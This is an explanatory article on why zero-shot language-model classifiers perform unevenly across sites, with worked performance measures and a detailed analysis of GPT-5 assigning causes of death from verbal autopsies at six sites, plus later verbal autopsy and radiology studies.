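# Why zero-shot language models classify better at some sites than at others, and how to find out before deployment

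## Zero-shot classification, sites and the measures of performance

In zero-shot classification, a language model sorts records into categories using written instructions alone, with no training on labelled examples of the task. A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. The models behind chatbots can also read an emergency department note and report whether the patient had a fever, or read an interview with a bereaved family and name a probable cause of death. Such work used to require human coders or a purpose-built program trained on labelled records. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) reviewed 65 studies published between 2020 and the autumn of 2024. The most common application was support for clinical decisions, with 29 studies. In 35 studies the researchers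 trained a model further on labelled examples, while 17 relied on prompting. More than 80% of the 65 studies used English-language data.

The zero-shot approach is attractive because any number of hospitals or countries can use the same model and instructions with no further work. But the same set-up may do well at one site and badly at another, and an average over all sites hides the difference.

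### From record to label

The classifier receives the record, the instructions and the list of allowed categories. In *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026) give about the shortest possible example, "Classify whether the patient in this text has fever or not", followed by the text. Prompts in actual use are longer. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) tested eleven models on five public text collections with between 3 and 151 categories. Their prompts had separate sections for the context, the task, the input format with the permitted labels, and the record.

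The model then generates its answer token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and software turns that answer into a category. The software can search the text for one of the permitted labels, or the prompt can specify a structured format such as JSON. Either way, the model sometimes returns an answer that is unreadable or not a permitted label. Cook and Song counted these answers as wrong; they made up 0.22% of the output of the smallest Gemma 4 model they tested and 0.01% of the output of the largest. Constrained decoding avoids the problem by blocking, at each step, every token that could not lead to a permitted label, but this sometimes leaves only continuations to which the model gave very low probability.

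Small decisions of this sort affect the scores. When Cook and Song replaced the category names with single letters, accuracy fell by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. A published accuracy therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and method of reading the answers, and an organisation that changes any of these has a different classifier. Some set-ups also return a confidence, which either the model outputs in words or numbers or the software computes from the token probabilities.

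### How loosely people use "zero-shot"

Spiero and colleagues define the terms in the usual way. A zero-shot prompt contains only a description of the task, a one-shot prompt adds one labelled example, and a few-shot prompt adds two or more. *Adapting Generative Large Language Models for Information Extraction* points out that examples in a prompt do not change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Some studies that compare sites use such examples. In *LAVA*, Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 prompts for assigning causes of death that include a fixed worked example for each age group, which is few-shot, strictly speaking. This makes little difference to a comparison of sites, because the classifier is still unadjusted, meaning that every site gets the same model and the same prompt, and nobody trains the model on local records.

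A second kind of looseness, with larger consequences, is that people often choose the prompt by trying several versions on labelled records. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) objects that a true zero-shot setting has no such records, and cites earlier work in which tuning the prompt alone had raised accuracy by 5%. The practice is still common. *LLMCARE*, a system for detecting cognitive impairment from speech transcripts, uses a "zero-shot" prompt chosen by testing several formulations.

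In *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025) wrote five prompts for finding respiratory symptoms in emergency notes and combined each with four ways of reading the output. They tested all 20 combinations with each of four models on 103 labelled notes from Boston Children's Hospital. The best prompt differed from model to model. GPT-4 Turbo did best with a list of what to include under each symptom, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with little more than the instruction to act as a chart reviewer. McMurry and colleagues call all of these prompts zero-shot, and no model's weights changed. In most published work, then, "zero-shot" means only that nobody trained the model on the task. Labelled records may well have shaped the prompt, and anyone at another hospital has reason to ask whose records they were.

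### Sites, reference labels and stakes

A site is a place or organisation, such as a hospital, a region or a survey team, whose records share a population, a way of writing and a way of labelling. Studies do not always report results for each site. McMurry and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo outside Boston on 308 notes from 21 emergency departments in Indiana and reported one pooled score. There were on average about 15 notes per department, too few to tell whether the model did badly at any one of them.

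The reference label is the category that the scorer treats as true, and its origin affects how high a model can score. In the symptom study, the labels record what the notes contain. Pairs of experts read the same notes as the model under shared guidelines, and they agreed almost perfectly (a mean kappa of 0.96, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). In the cause-of-death data that Chen and colleagues used, the labels rest on laboratory, pathology and imaging findings, according to *Bayesian Nested Latent Class Models for Cause-of-Death Assignment using Verbal Autopsies* (2021). A model that reads only an interview with the family never sees those findings, so it makes some errors that no reader of the interview could avoid.

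Case mix is the share of each true category among a site's records. It does not depend on the model, but it affects several of the scores people use to judge models.

A classification is high-stakes when an error can do serious harm that is hard to reverse. This can happen when a decision about one person depends on the label, or when the labels matter only through their totals. *Integrating a host biomarker with a large language model* describes the first case, in which GPT-4 Turbo diagnoses lower respiratory tract infection from a patient's notes and chest X-ray reports, and a missed infection would harm that patient. The second case arises when a health ministry wants to know what share of child deaths malaria causes. Chen and colleagues score individual labels by the proportion of deaths assigned the right cause, and totals by how close the estimated shares are to the true ones.

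A model can do well on one of the two scores and badly on the other. If it labels 100 malaria deaths as pneumonia and 100 pneumonia deaths as malaria, it is wrong 200 times, but the totals are still right. A model can also classify most records correctly and still get a total wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records belong to a category, and a model finds all 100 but wrongly adds 2% of the rest. It classifies 98% of the records correctly, but its total for the category is 298 instead of 100.

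### The measures, on one table

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through 32 performance measures on one real example, ADNEX, a conventional statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The arithmetic is the same for a language model. In the table, "high risk" means an estimated probability of at least 10%.

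| | Tumour malignant | Tumour benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified high risk | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Classified low risk | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Accuracy is the share of all records that the model classifies correctly, here 79% ((414 + 296) / 894). Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the model finds (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of records outside the category that the model correctly excludes (296 of 460, or 64%). Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of the model's positive answers that are right (414 of 578, or 72%). A surgeon with a "high risk" result needs the positive predictive value, because sensitivity applies only to true cases, and nobody knows at the moment of decision whether the patient is one.

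The F1 score for a category is the harmonic mean of its sensitivity and positive predictive value. This equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives. For malignant tumours that gives 828 / 1,012, or 0.82, and for benign ones 592 / 776, or 0.76. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.79. Each category counts equally however rare it is, so a model that ignores the rare ones cannot get a high macro-F1. F1 has no simple meaning, though, and it was the only one of the 32 measures to fail both of the tests that Van Calster and colleagues set for a good measure. Opitz (2024) warns in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that a second formula is also called macro-F1. It averages sensitivity and positive predictive value over the categories first and then takes their harmonic mean, and the two results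 can differ by as much as 0.5.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so calculating it requires a score for each record as well as a label. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91. Cook and Song use AUROC to measure how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones, not how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones.

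AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay at 0.91 if someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100. Measuring calibration would reveal the error. A model is well calibrated if, among the records to which it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% belong to the category. ADNEX ranked these women well, but its probabilities were too low. There were 23% more malignant tumours than its estimates implied.

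Choosing the 10% threshold is a judgement about harm, because it means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each woman with cancer who gets the surgery she needs. A language model that returns only a label has no visible threshold, but the wording of the prompt has a similar effect. Telling the model to count doubtful mentions of a symptom will tend to raise sensitivity and lower specificity, much as a lower threshold would.

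### What a rarer category does to the scores

Suppose ADNEX moves to a clinic where malignant tumours are rarer, and suppose it treats each kind of tumour exactly as before. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula for what happens next, in which prevalence is the share of records that truly belong to the category:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

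If 5% of 1,000 women have a malignant tumour, the model finds about 48 of the 50 cancers. It also wrongly gives a positive answer for about 339 of the 950 women with benign tumours, so only 48 of its 387 positive answers are right.

| Share of tumours that are malignant | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% (as observed) | 95% | 64% | 72% | 79% | 0.79 |
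| 20% | 95% | 64% | 40% | 71% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 95% | 64% | 12% | 66% | 0.50 |

Positive predictive value drops from 72% to 12%, and accuracy and macro-F1 fall with it. Opitz shows that macro-F1 changes with the case mix, unlike the sensitivity for each category, even though people often choose macro-F1 because it treats all categories alike. Two sites can therefore have quite different macro-F1 scores even when the model handles every type of case identically at both.

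The same effect can make a model look better than it is. McMurry and colleagues selected their Boston notes to include at least 30 positive examples of each of the 11 symptoms, which is a sensible way to measure performance on rare symptoms. In a department where few patients report a loss of smell, a larger share of the model's positive answers for that symptom will be false than in the study.

Monaghan and colleagues concede that sensitivity and specificity, though assumed to be fixed, can vary in practice with the population and the study design. For example, hospitals see patients later in the course of a disease than family doctors do, and advanced cases are often easier to recognise.

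### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's test data and the data it is used on. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard types by what changes and what stays the same.

In label shift, the case mix differs between sites, but records of the same category look alike across sites. For example, a disease may be twice as common at one hospital as at another but produce the same symptoms at both. The sites in the table above differ only in this way.

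In covariate shift, the records differ between sites, but the same record would get the same reference label at each site. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model built on younger patients and then applied to an older population. Another example is a hospital whose doctors write tersely, provided that a given note would get the same label at any site.

In concept shift, the same record would tend to get a different reference label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. An unchanged model that keeps giving the old label loses accuracy.

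Butler and colleagues consider mixtures of these types of shift more common in health care than pure cases. Even pure label shift may change the best answer for a doubtful case, because when a disease spreads, the same ambiguous symptoms are more likely to be caused by it.

Telling the types apart matters because the remedies differ. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts employment from census data. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Maryland might have more of the kinds of people for whom the model already predicted poorly, in which case giving such people more weight in the West Virginia data could help. Or people with the same characteristics might have different chances of having a job in the two states, in which case the developers may need new data from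 Maryland.

### Why a model with no task training is still exposed

Much of this literature defines shift as a departure from the training data. A zero-shot classifier has not been trained on the task, but it does have training data, and nobody outside the company knows much about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data were among the most opaque topics. A hospital therefore cannot look up whether notes like its own were common in the training data. It also cannot be sure what a good score on a public dataset means, because no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests on which it reports results. Cook and Song acknowledge this uncertainty about the models in their own study.

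Developers can also fit a classifier to one site when they set it up. They choose the prompt, the category list and any threshold while looking at particular records, which usually come from one place. McMurry and colleagues used 103 notes from a children's hospital. For the GPT-4 Turbo diagnosis of respiratory infection, the researchers refined the prompt on five patients. A category list that suits one region may lack a disease that is common in another, and a model that must choose from the list will then misclassify every case of that disease. Worked examples in a prompt can also suit one place better than another. In Chen and colleagues' prompts, the example for children bases a malaria diagnosis partly on the child's living "in an endemic area", which is good reasoning in rural Tanzania but less useful where malaria is rare.

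A prompt from one hospital can still work at another. With the same prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's F1, computed over all symptoms together, was 91.4% on the Boston test notes and 94.0% on the pooled Indiana notes. The F1 of a method that relied on the hospitals' diagnosis codes fell from 45.1% in Boston to 26.9% in Indiana. GPT-4 Turbo's result is encouraging for that task, although a pooled figure could hide poor performance in one department.

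In a leave-one-site-out test, developers reserve one site for scoring and use the others for all development, including the choice of prompt and threshold, then repeat this for each site. Chen and colleagues ran the test on six sites in four countries to imitate an organisation that has no labelled records of its own.

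## One model at six sites: assigning causes of death with GPT-5

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5 on records of deaths from six sites in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania. Each record is a verbal autopsy, an interview in which a fieldworker asks relatives or caregivers about the illness and events before a death, so that a physician or a program can infer the cause. Countries rely on verbal autopsies where many people die without a doctor nearby. According to *Bayesian Nested Latent Class Models for Cause-of-Death Assignment using Verbal Autopsies*, only about two-thirds of the world's deaths are officially registered, and up to half of those have no recorded cause or only a vague one.

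In the interview, the fieldworker goes through a long questionnaire, mostly yes/no questions about symptoms, and also asks the family to describe the death in their own words. Chu (2025), in *Leveraging Language Models and Machine Learning in Verbal Autopsy Analysis*, points out that physicians rely mainly on this free narrative, while the standard programs use only the questionnaire. A language model can take both the narrative and the questionnaire answers as input.

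### The PHMRC data

Measuring accuracy requires deaths for which researchers have both a family interview and a reliable diagnosis. One of the few such collections comes from the Population Health Metrics Research Consortium (PHMRC), a group of universities and health institutes that began its study in 2005. *Population Health Metrics Research Consortium gold standard verbal autopsy validation study* (Murray, Lopez and colleagues, 2011) describes how the consortium searched hospital records for deaths that met strict criteria. The highest level of proof was a tissue sample for breast cancer and, for a heart attack, evidence such as ECG changes or raised heart enzymes within the three months before death. Even in the most sophisticated hospitals, fewer than a third of deaths qualified. Interviewers who did not know the diagnosis then visited the families.

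The consortium collected data on 12,542 deaths, 7,836 of them among adults, defined as people aged 12 or over. It reduced 53 adult causes to 34 by merging the rarest ones and those often confused with one another in its analyses. For example, it combined all six maternal causes into one category. Assigning causes from this list is easier than it would be from a physician's list, because the merging removed some of the hardest distinctions.

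The six sites differ in much more than country. The deaths from Uttar Pradesh, India, came from one university hospital in Lucknow, and those from Mexico from 36 public hospitals. The five participating hospitals in Dar es Salaam included Tanzania's only cancer treatment centre. Pemba is a small, almost entirely rural Tanzanian island where most health facilities had no certified doctor. The "Bohol" records come mostly from that Philippine island, but 467 of the deaths occurred in two Manila hospitals. In Andhra Pradesh, India, the consortium worked with four hospitals in and around Hyderabad.

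The sites also differ in case mix. *From Narratives to Numbers* (Fan, Visokay and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4 on the same narratives, sorted the adult deaths into five broad groups. Non-communicable diseases were the largest group at every site, but they outnumbered the next largest by six to one in Mexico and only five to four in Pemba. This difference alone would be pure label shift, but relatives at different sites also report symptoms differently. *Bayesian Nested Latent Class Models for Cause-of-Death Assignment using Verbal Autopsies* shows that, among deaths from the same cause, the share of families who mentioned trouble breathing varied considerably from site to site.

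### What GPT-5 received

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the records of 7,580 adults, 1,960 children and 2,438 newborns (including stillbirths). The lists of permitted causes had 34 entries for adults, 21 for children and 6 for newborns. Each record contained the person's age and sex, the site's name, the questionnaire answers, any narrative, and a note on access to medical care.

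The prompt instructs the model to act as an experienced coder of verbal autopsies. The model must construct a timeline from the first symptoms to death and distinguish the underlying disease from its complications. It must then weigh what is common in the region against the details of the case, choose a cause from the list and justify the choice in one sentence. The instructions for each age group include criteria for telling similar causes apart. The printed template specifies a single cause, but for the evaluation the model returned up to five, in order of likelihood and with high, medium or low confidence.

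One of these criteria fits the reference labels poorly. The adult prompt describes a heart attack as crushing chest pain and collapse within an hour, and assigns slow decline with breathlessness and swelling to "other cardiovascular diseases". The PHMRC criteria accept proof of a heart attack at any time in the three months before death. If someone had a heart attack in March and died of its effects in May, the data could label the death a heart attack, while the prompt would steer the model to "other cardiovascular diseases".

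The study compared GPT-5 with three kinds of trained model:

- LCVA, the statistical model from *Bayesian Nested Latent Class Models*, which reads only the questionnaire and whose developers designed it for data from several differing sites.
- Embedding-based classifiers. An embedding model turns the text of each record into a list of 1,024 numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a simple statistical classifier learns to predict the cause from them.
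- Ensembles that combine the outputs of the other models.

In each round of the leave-one-site-out test, these models learned from five sites and predicted causes at the sixth. GPT-5 had no such training step, and its prompts stayed the same in every round. Those five sites affected its results only through a later adjustment of its probabilities. The prompts were not independent of the test sites, since the worked example for adults is a heart attack in Mexico and the one for children is a malaria death in rural Tanzania.

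### How the study scored deaths and totals

A classification counts as correct if the model's first choice was the true cause of death, so accuracy among deaths from a single cause is the same as sensitivity for that cause.

The measure for totals is CSMF accuracy, named after the cause-specific mortality fraction (CSMF), which is the share of all deaths due to one cause:

CSMF accuracy = 1 − (sum over all causes of |estimated share − true share|) / (2 × (1 − smallest true share))

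The estimated share of a cause is the average probability that the model gives it across all deaths at the site. Suppose three causes truly account for 50%, 30% and 20% of deaths, and the model estimates 40%, 30% and 30%. The absolute differences add up to 0.2. The largest total error possible comes from assigning every death to the rarest cause, and equals 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6, where 0.2 is that cause's true share. CSMF accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of the actual error to the largest possible error, so here it is 1 − 0.2 / 1.6, or 0.875.

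A score of 0 is so hard to reach that middling scores can look better than they are. Flaxman, Serina and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causes of death in populations*, calculated that picking causes at random, each with equal probability, scores about 0.632 on average when the list of causes is long, and they recommend rescaling the measure so that random guessing scores 0. But *Non-confirming replication of "Performance of InSilicoVA for assigning causes of death"* objects that this figure assumes a hypothetical spread of true case mixes, which may not resemble the mix at any real site. For example, if a site's deaths fell evenly into only 12 of the 34 causes, random guessing over all 34 would score about 0.35.

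### From the average to single causes at single sites

GPT-5's first choice was right for 48.6% of adults, 50.5% of children and 53.5% of newborns, according to the paper's abstract. These are averages of the site results, so Pemba, with 297 adult deaths in the PHMRC data, counts as much as Dar es Salaam with 1,718. GPT-5 beat the earlier statistical methods by 5 to 10 percentage points. That gives a health ministry a good reason to choose GPT-5 over those methods, but the averages don't show in which places or for which diseases it is least accurate.

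Before any adjustment, GPT-5's estimated totals for adults had a CSMF accuracy between 0.71 and 0.79 at five sites and 0.58 in Pemba. LCVA scored even lower in Pemba, at 0.46, but it beat the unadjusted GPT-5 in Andhra Pradesh, Mexico and Uttar Pradesh. GPT-5's advantage in labelling individual deaths did not always produce better totals.

GPT-5's average performance differed by cause of death. It recognised more than 90% of maternal deaths, about 85% of breast cancer deaths and 73% of road traffic deaths, which families can usually describe unambiguously. It did much worse on diseases with overlapping symptoms and often confused heart attacks with strokes. A ministry can't tell from these averages alone whether it could trust GPT-5 to count maternal and road deaths in a particular place.

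Chen and colleagues also broke down the results for 19 of the 34 adult causes by site. The table below shows ten of these causes and the number of adult deaths that Murray and colleagues report for each site (slightly more than GPT-5 received). Percentages are the share of deaths from each cause that GPT-5 identified, and a dash means the site had no deaths from that cause.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Bohol | Dar es Salaam | Mexico | Pemba | Uttar Pradesh |
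|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult deaths in the PHMRC data | 1,554 | 1,260 | 1,718 | 1,588 | 297 | 1,419 |
| Average narrative length (words) | 90 | 175 | 12 | 63 | 16 | 57 |
| Maternal | 90% | 93% | 83% | 79% | 65% | 94% |
| Tuberculosis | 81% | 73% | 35% | 65% | 83% | 67% |
| Stroke | 70% | 82% | 65% | 50% | – | 84% |
| Road traffic | 87% | 94% | 81% | 39% | 78% | 44% |
| Drowning | 59% | 75% | 78% | – | 75% | 15% |
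| Falls | 44% | 76% | 27% | 26% | 64% | 27% |
| Fires | 54% | 83% | 42% | 25% | 50% | 13% |
| Heart attack | 43% | 22% | 0% | 18% | – | 65% |
| Diabetes | 34% | 40% | 19% | 24% | 45% | 6% |
| Pneumonia | 38% | 29% | 12% | 23% | 14% | 13% |

GPT-5 did not identify road traffic deaths reliably at every site. It found 94% of them in Bohol but only 39% in Mexico and 44% in Uttar Pradesh. For maternal deaths, the overall figure of more than 90% overstates how well the model did at a typical site. The unweighted average of the six sites is 84%, so the overall figure must come largely from sites where the model did well.

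The results from Uttar Pradesh are the most surprising. GPT-5 did better there than at any other site on maternal deaths, strokes and heart attacks, yet it missed most deaths from injuries, including 85% of drownings and 87% of deaths by fire. A good average for the site or for injuries would have hidden this combination. The reason for it is unclear because the table gives only the share of deaths the model identified, not the categories it assigned to the rest. Local speech or customs are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 identified 97% of drownings and 93% of fire deaths among children in Uttar Pradesh. The adult records or the adult prompt probably contributed.

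The share of heart attack deaths that GPT-5 identified ranged from 0% in Dar es Salaam to 65% in Uttar Pradesh. It found only 22% in Bohol, even though families' accounts were by far the longest there, and 18% in Mexico, even with the worked example.

### How much the narratives explain

Chen and colleagues suggest that performance is better where narratives are richer, and compare Bohol, where narratives averaged 175 words, with Dar es Salaam, where they averaged 12. When they grouped the records by narrative length, accuracy rose from 49.4% for narratives of up to 250 characters to 63.2% for those above 1,000. A 12-word account can hardly describe how an illness developed over weeks, but it can be enough to identify a drowning. GPT-5 identified a slightly higher share of drownings in Dar es Salaam than in Bohol.

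But narrative length does not explain the ranking of the sites. Across the ten causes (of 19 in the full table) that occurred at all six sites, weighted equally, GPT-5 found an average of 64% of the deaths in Bohol, 52% in Pemba, 50% in Andhra Pradesh, 35% in Uttar Pradesh, 34% in Dar es Salaam and 30% in Mexico. Pemba ranks well above Mexico even though its narratives have 16 words and Mexico's have 63. The comparison by length also pools the sites. Many of the longest narratives presumably come from Bohol, so some of the apparent benefit of length may be due to other features of that site, such as how its interviewers worked or how its hospitals made diagnoses.

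Some narratives, whatever their length, give no clue to the cause of death. In the GPT-4 study by Fan and colleagues, this was true of 1,503 of 6,763 narratives. The most common of these 1,503 recorded only that the interviewee had thanked the interviewer. GPT-5 also had the questionnaire answers, so it may still have been able to assign the correct cause when a narrative was missing or empty.

Pemba's second place is also odd because its CSMF accuracy was the lowest of the six sites. In Dar es Salaam, by contrast, GPT-5 missed about two-thirds of deaths, averaged across the ten causes, but its CSMF accuracy was 0.77. Errors on individual deaths can cancel out in the totals for each cause. They evidently did so less in Pemba, although chance may have played a part because there were so few deaths.

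Pemba was also the site where the embedding-based classifiers beat both GPT-5 and LCVA, while GPT-5 was the best single model at most other sites. Chen and colleagues do not explain this. The classifiers may have done better because they had learned from the equally terse Tanzanian narratives in Dar es Salaam. An organisation that picked the model with the best average across sites would have picked the wrong one for individual diagnoses in Pemba, and would have needed labelled records from the island to find out.

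### The recalibration that failed in Pemba

GPT-5 gave ranked lists of causes with rough confidence levels, but estimating each cause's share of deaths well requires probabilities. Chen and colleagues therefore assigned fixed weights to the model's top five choices, with no choice weighted more than the one ranked above it, and used different weights for different confidence levels. They divided any remaining probability among the other causes in proportion to how common each was at the five training sites. They chose the weights that brought the estimated shares as close as possible to the true shares at those sites, then applied them to the sixth. The procedure uses no labels from the sixth site, unlike methods that correct estimated shares with locally measured misclassification rates.

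| CSMF accuracy, adults | GPT-5 | GPT-5 recalibrated | Change | LCVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | 0.78 | 0.85 | +0.07 | 0.80 |
| Bohol | 0.79 | 0.80 | +0.01 | 0.71 |
| Dar es Salaam | 0.77 | 0.81 | +0.04 | 0.70 |
| Mexico | 0.71 | 0.83 | +0.12 | 0.75 |
| Pemba | 0.58 | 0.53 | −0.05 | 0.46 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 0.76 | 0.80 | +0.04 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.77 | +0.04 | 0.71 |

The average rose from 0.73 to 0.77, and Chen and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, but the estimates got worse at the one site where they were already poor.

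This outcome is understandable because the method pulls the estimates towards the case mix of the other sites. That helps if the new site resembles them, but Pemba does not. Seven of the 19 causes in the published table, including stroke, heart attack and AIDS, had no deaths there. If the five weights add up to 0.8, for example, a fifth of the probability for each death in Pemba goes to causes that GPT-5 did not name. Some of that goes to stroke, because stroke is common at the other sites.

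Flaxman and colleagues show how well a method can score using only a borrowed case mix. They built a deliberately useless method that ignores the interview and draws each cause at random from the training records. With 35 causes and the same case mix in the training and test data, it scored 0.945 on their rescaled measure, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0. When they varied the case mix of the test data, its score fell to 0.007. So the gains at the other five sites in Chen and colleagues' study may be partly due to the similarity of those sites. The recalibration did not improve any individual diagnosis, because it left the order of GPT-5's choices unchanged.

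Both of GPT-5's scores in Pemba are below 0.632, the average Flaxman and colleagues calculated for random guessing. The model was not necessarily worse than chance there, because random guessing would probably score lower at a site where so many causes are absent. The fall from 0.58 to 0.53 is less ambiguous because both scores are for the same deaths.

Recalibration improved the estimates at all five other sites. A team with labelled data from those sites but none from Pemba could reasonably have expected it to help in Pemba too.

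### Limits of the evidence

Chen and colleagues publish neither confidence intervals nor the number of deaths behind each percentage in the breakdown. Judging by the totals that Murray and colleagues report, many of these numbers are probably small. The whole collection includes 202 adult road traffic deaths, or about 34 per site. Pemba had 297 adult deaths, an average of fewer than nine for each of the 34 causes, and with nine deaths, a single one changes the percentage by 11 points. Small counts probably explain some of the extreme results, such as GPT-5 identifying none of the adult malaria deaths in Pemba but all of those among children. The large differences for common causes deserve more confidence, but intervals for them can't be calculated without the counts.

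The figures for newborns are inconsistent. The abstract gives an average of 53.5% across sites, which is below the entire range of 60% to 80% given in the appendix. The detailed results fit the appendix better, because GPT-5 recognised 84% to 100% of stillbirths at each site, and stillbirths made up 38% of the newborn deaths in the original collection.

All the deaths occurred in hospitals, because only hospitals could prove the cause. Verbal autopsy is meant mainly for deaths outside hospitals. Families of hospital patients may repeat what the doctors told them, and Murray and colleagues cite earlier work in China in which such information greatly improved the accuracy of physicians and of one statistical method. GPT-5 received the families' full accounts, including any such information. Its accuracy could well be lower for people who died at home without a diagnosis, and a study of hospital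 deaths alone cannot measure by how much.

Chen and colleagues report that the interviews date from 2007 to 2010. The public narratives are almost all in English, so the results provide little evidence about GPT-5's accuracy on records in other languages. *A de-identified database of 11,979 verbal autopsy open-ended responses* (Flaxman, Harman and colleagues, 2018) made the families' narratives public seven years before GPT-5 appeared. The model's training data may have included some of them, which could have raised its scores.

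### Later studies

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the six-site test with a model newer than GPT-5. Two later verbal autopsy studies offer some comparison, with very different results.

Wen, Assalif and colleagues (2025), in *Computer assisted verbal autopsy*, gave GPT-5 the narratives of 6,939 deaths from a national survey in Sierra Leone and asked, in a one-sentence prompt, for the most probable diagnostic code. They then grouped the codes into 19 causes for adults, 10 for children and 7 for newborns. GPT-5's cause-specific mortality fraction (CSMF) accuracy was 0.90. On a chance-corrected score for individual deaths, where 1 is full agreement, GPT-5 reached 0.71, GPT-4 0.61 and GPT-3.5 0.56. Two widely used statistical programs, InterVA-5 and InSilicoVA, each scored 0.44.

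The reference labels in Sierra Leone came from physicians who read the interviews, so the scores measure agreement with physicians, not with the true cause. The researchers kept only the 58% of records on which two physicians agreed at the first attempt, which presumably removed many of the hardest cases. The breakdown by age is still informative, because GPT-5 scored 0.82 on malaria among children, but no model scored above 0.50 on malaria among adults. The survey covered about 660 small areas, but the article gives no results by area.

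*Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model* (Carshon-Marsh, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses much stricter reference labels. In this study of six African countries, expert panels had determined the causes of death of young children from tissue samples, laboratory tests and clinical records. GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, reached a CSMF accuracy of only 0.36 for children between one month and five years old. It found 60 of the 130 malaria deaths, and 37% of its malaria diagnoses were right. InSilicoVA and InterVA-5 did worse, with CSMF accuracies of 0.07 and 0.08.

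The gap between 0.90 and 0.36 could be due to the two studies' different models, age groups and reference labels. Carshon-Marsh and colleagues also had no real narratives, so they generated substitutes from the questionnaire answers, which may have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage.

Their article reports how common malaria was in each country but gives the model's accuracy only for all six combined. Malaria caused 30% of the deaths in this age group at the Sierra Leone sites and none in Ethiopia or South Africa. The 37% therefore combines places where a malaria diagnosis was often plausible with two countries where any malaria diagnosis was wrong.

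## How much performance varies between sites in other tasks

Across the six verbal autopsy sites, the share of deaths whose cause GPT-5 correctly identified, averaged over ten causes, ranged from 30% to 64%. Assigning a cause of death from a family's account is unusually hard, and many hospitals want something simpler, such as checking whether a radiology report mentions a fracture. A plausible hypothesis is that performance varies little between sites when the record states the answer, and a lot when the model must infer it.

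Measuring how much performance varies between sites requires studies that ran one model with one prompt at several sites and published the results for each. Few studies did exactly that, and the closest are all medical, so they cannot show whether the same pattern holds for non-medical tasks such as moderating online content in different countries.

### Radiology reports at six academic centres

Researchers tested whether a single prompt could label radiology reports at six American centres: the Mayo Clinic, the University of California campuses in San Francisco (UCSF) and Irvine, Massachusetts General Hospital, the Moffitt Cancer Center and Emory University. Each centre collected 500 reports, 100 for each of five findings: liver metastases, bleeding around the brain, pneumonia, a fracture of the neck vertebrae, and growth of a glioma, a type of brain tumour. Ridley reports in *LLMs perform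 well for annotating radiology reports* that the team developed the prompt at Mayo. Every centre then received a script that ran a language model on the centre's computers and compared the answers with labels from local investigators.

The journal article, *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025), reports "high consistency across sites and pathologies" in its abstract. An earlier conference abstract, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multi-Institutional Radiology Report Annotation* (Moassefi, Folio and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for four of the centres, including results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, at three of them. The model's average accuracy was 91.0% at UCSF, 93.2% at Massachusetts General and 93.6% at Mayo. With 500 reports per site, chance alone could produce differences of this size. A second Mayo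 result for the same model was 90.4%, so the two runs at Mayo differed by more than the three hospitals did.

Accuracy on single findings varied much more between sites. On one of the five findings, it was 78% at UCSF, 82% at Massachusetts General and 96% at Mayo. On another, the order was reversed, with 99%, 97% and 89%. Each figure is based on about 100 reports, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap. The two differences largely cancelled out in the average.

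The prompt mattered as well. Massachusetts General also tried a set-up labelled "simple", presumably with a shorter prompt. Accuracy rose from 82% to 97% on the first of those two findings and fell from 97% to 66% on the other. The average moved by only two points, so a hospital comparing only averages would have missed that the simple set-up misread a third of the reports on one finding.

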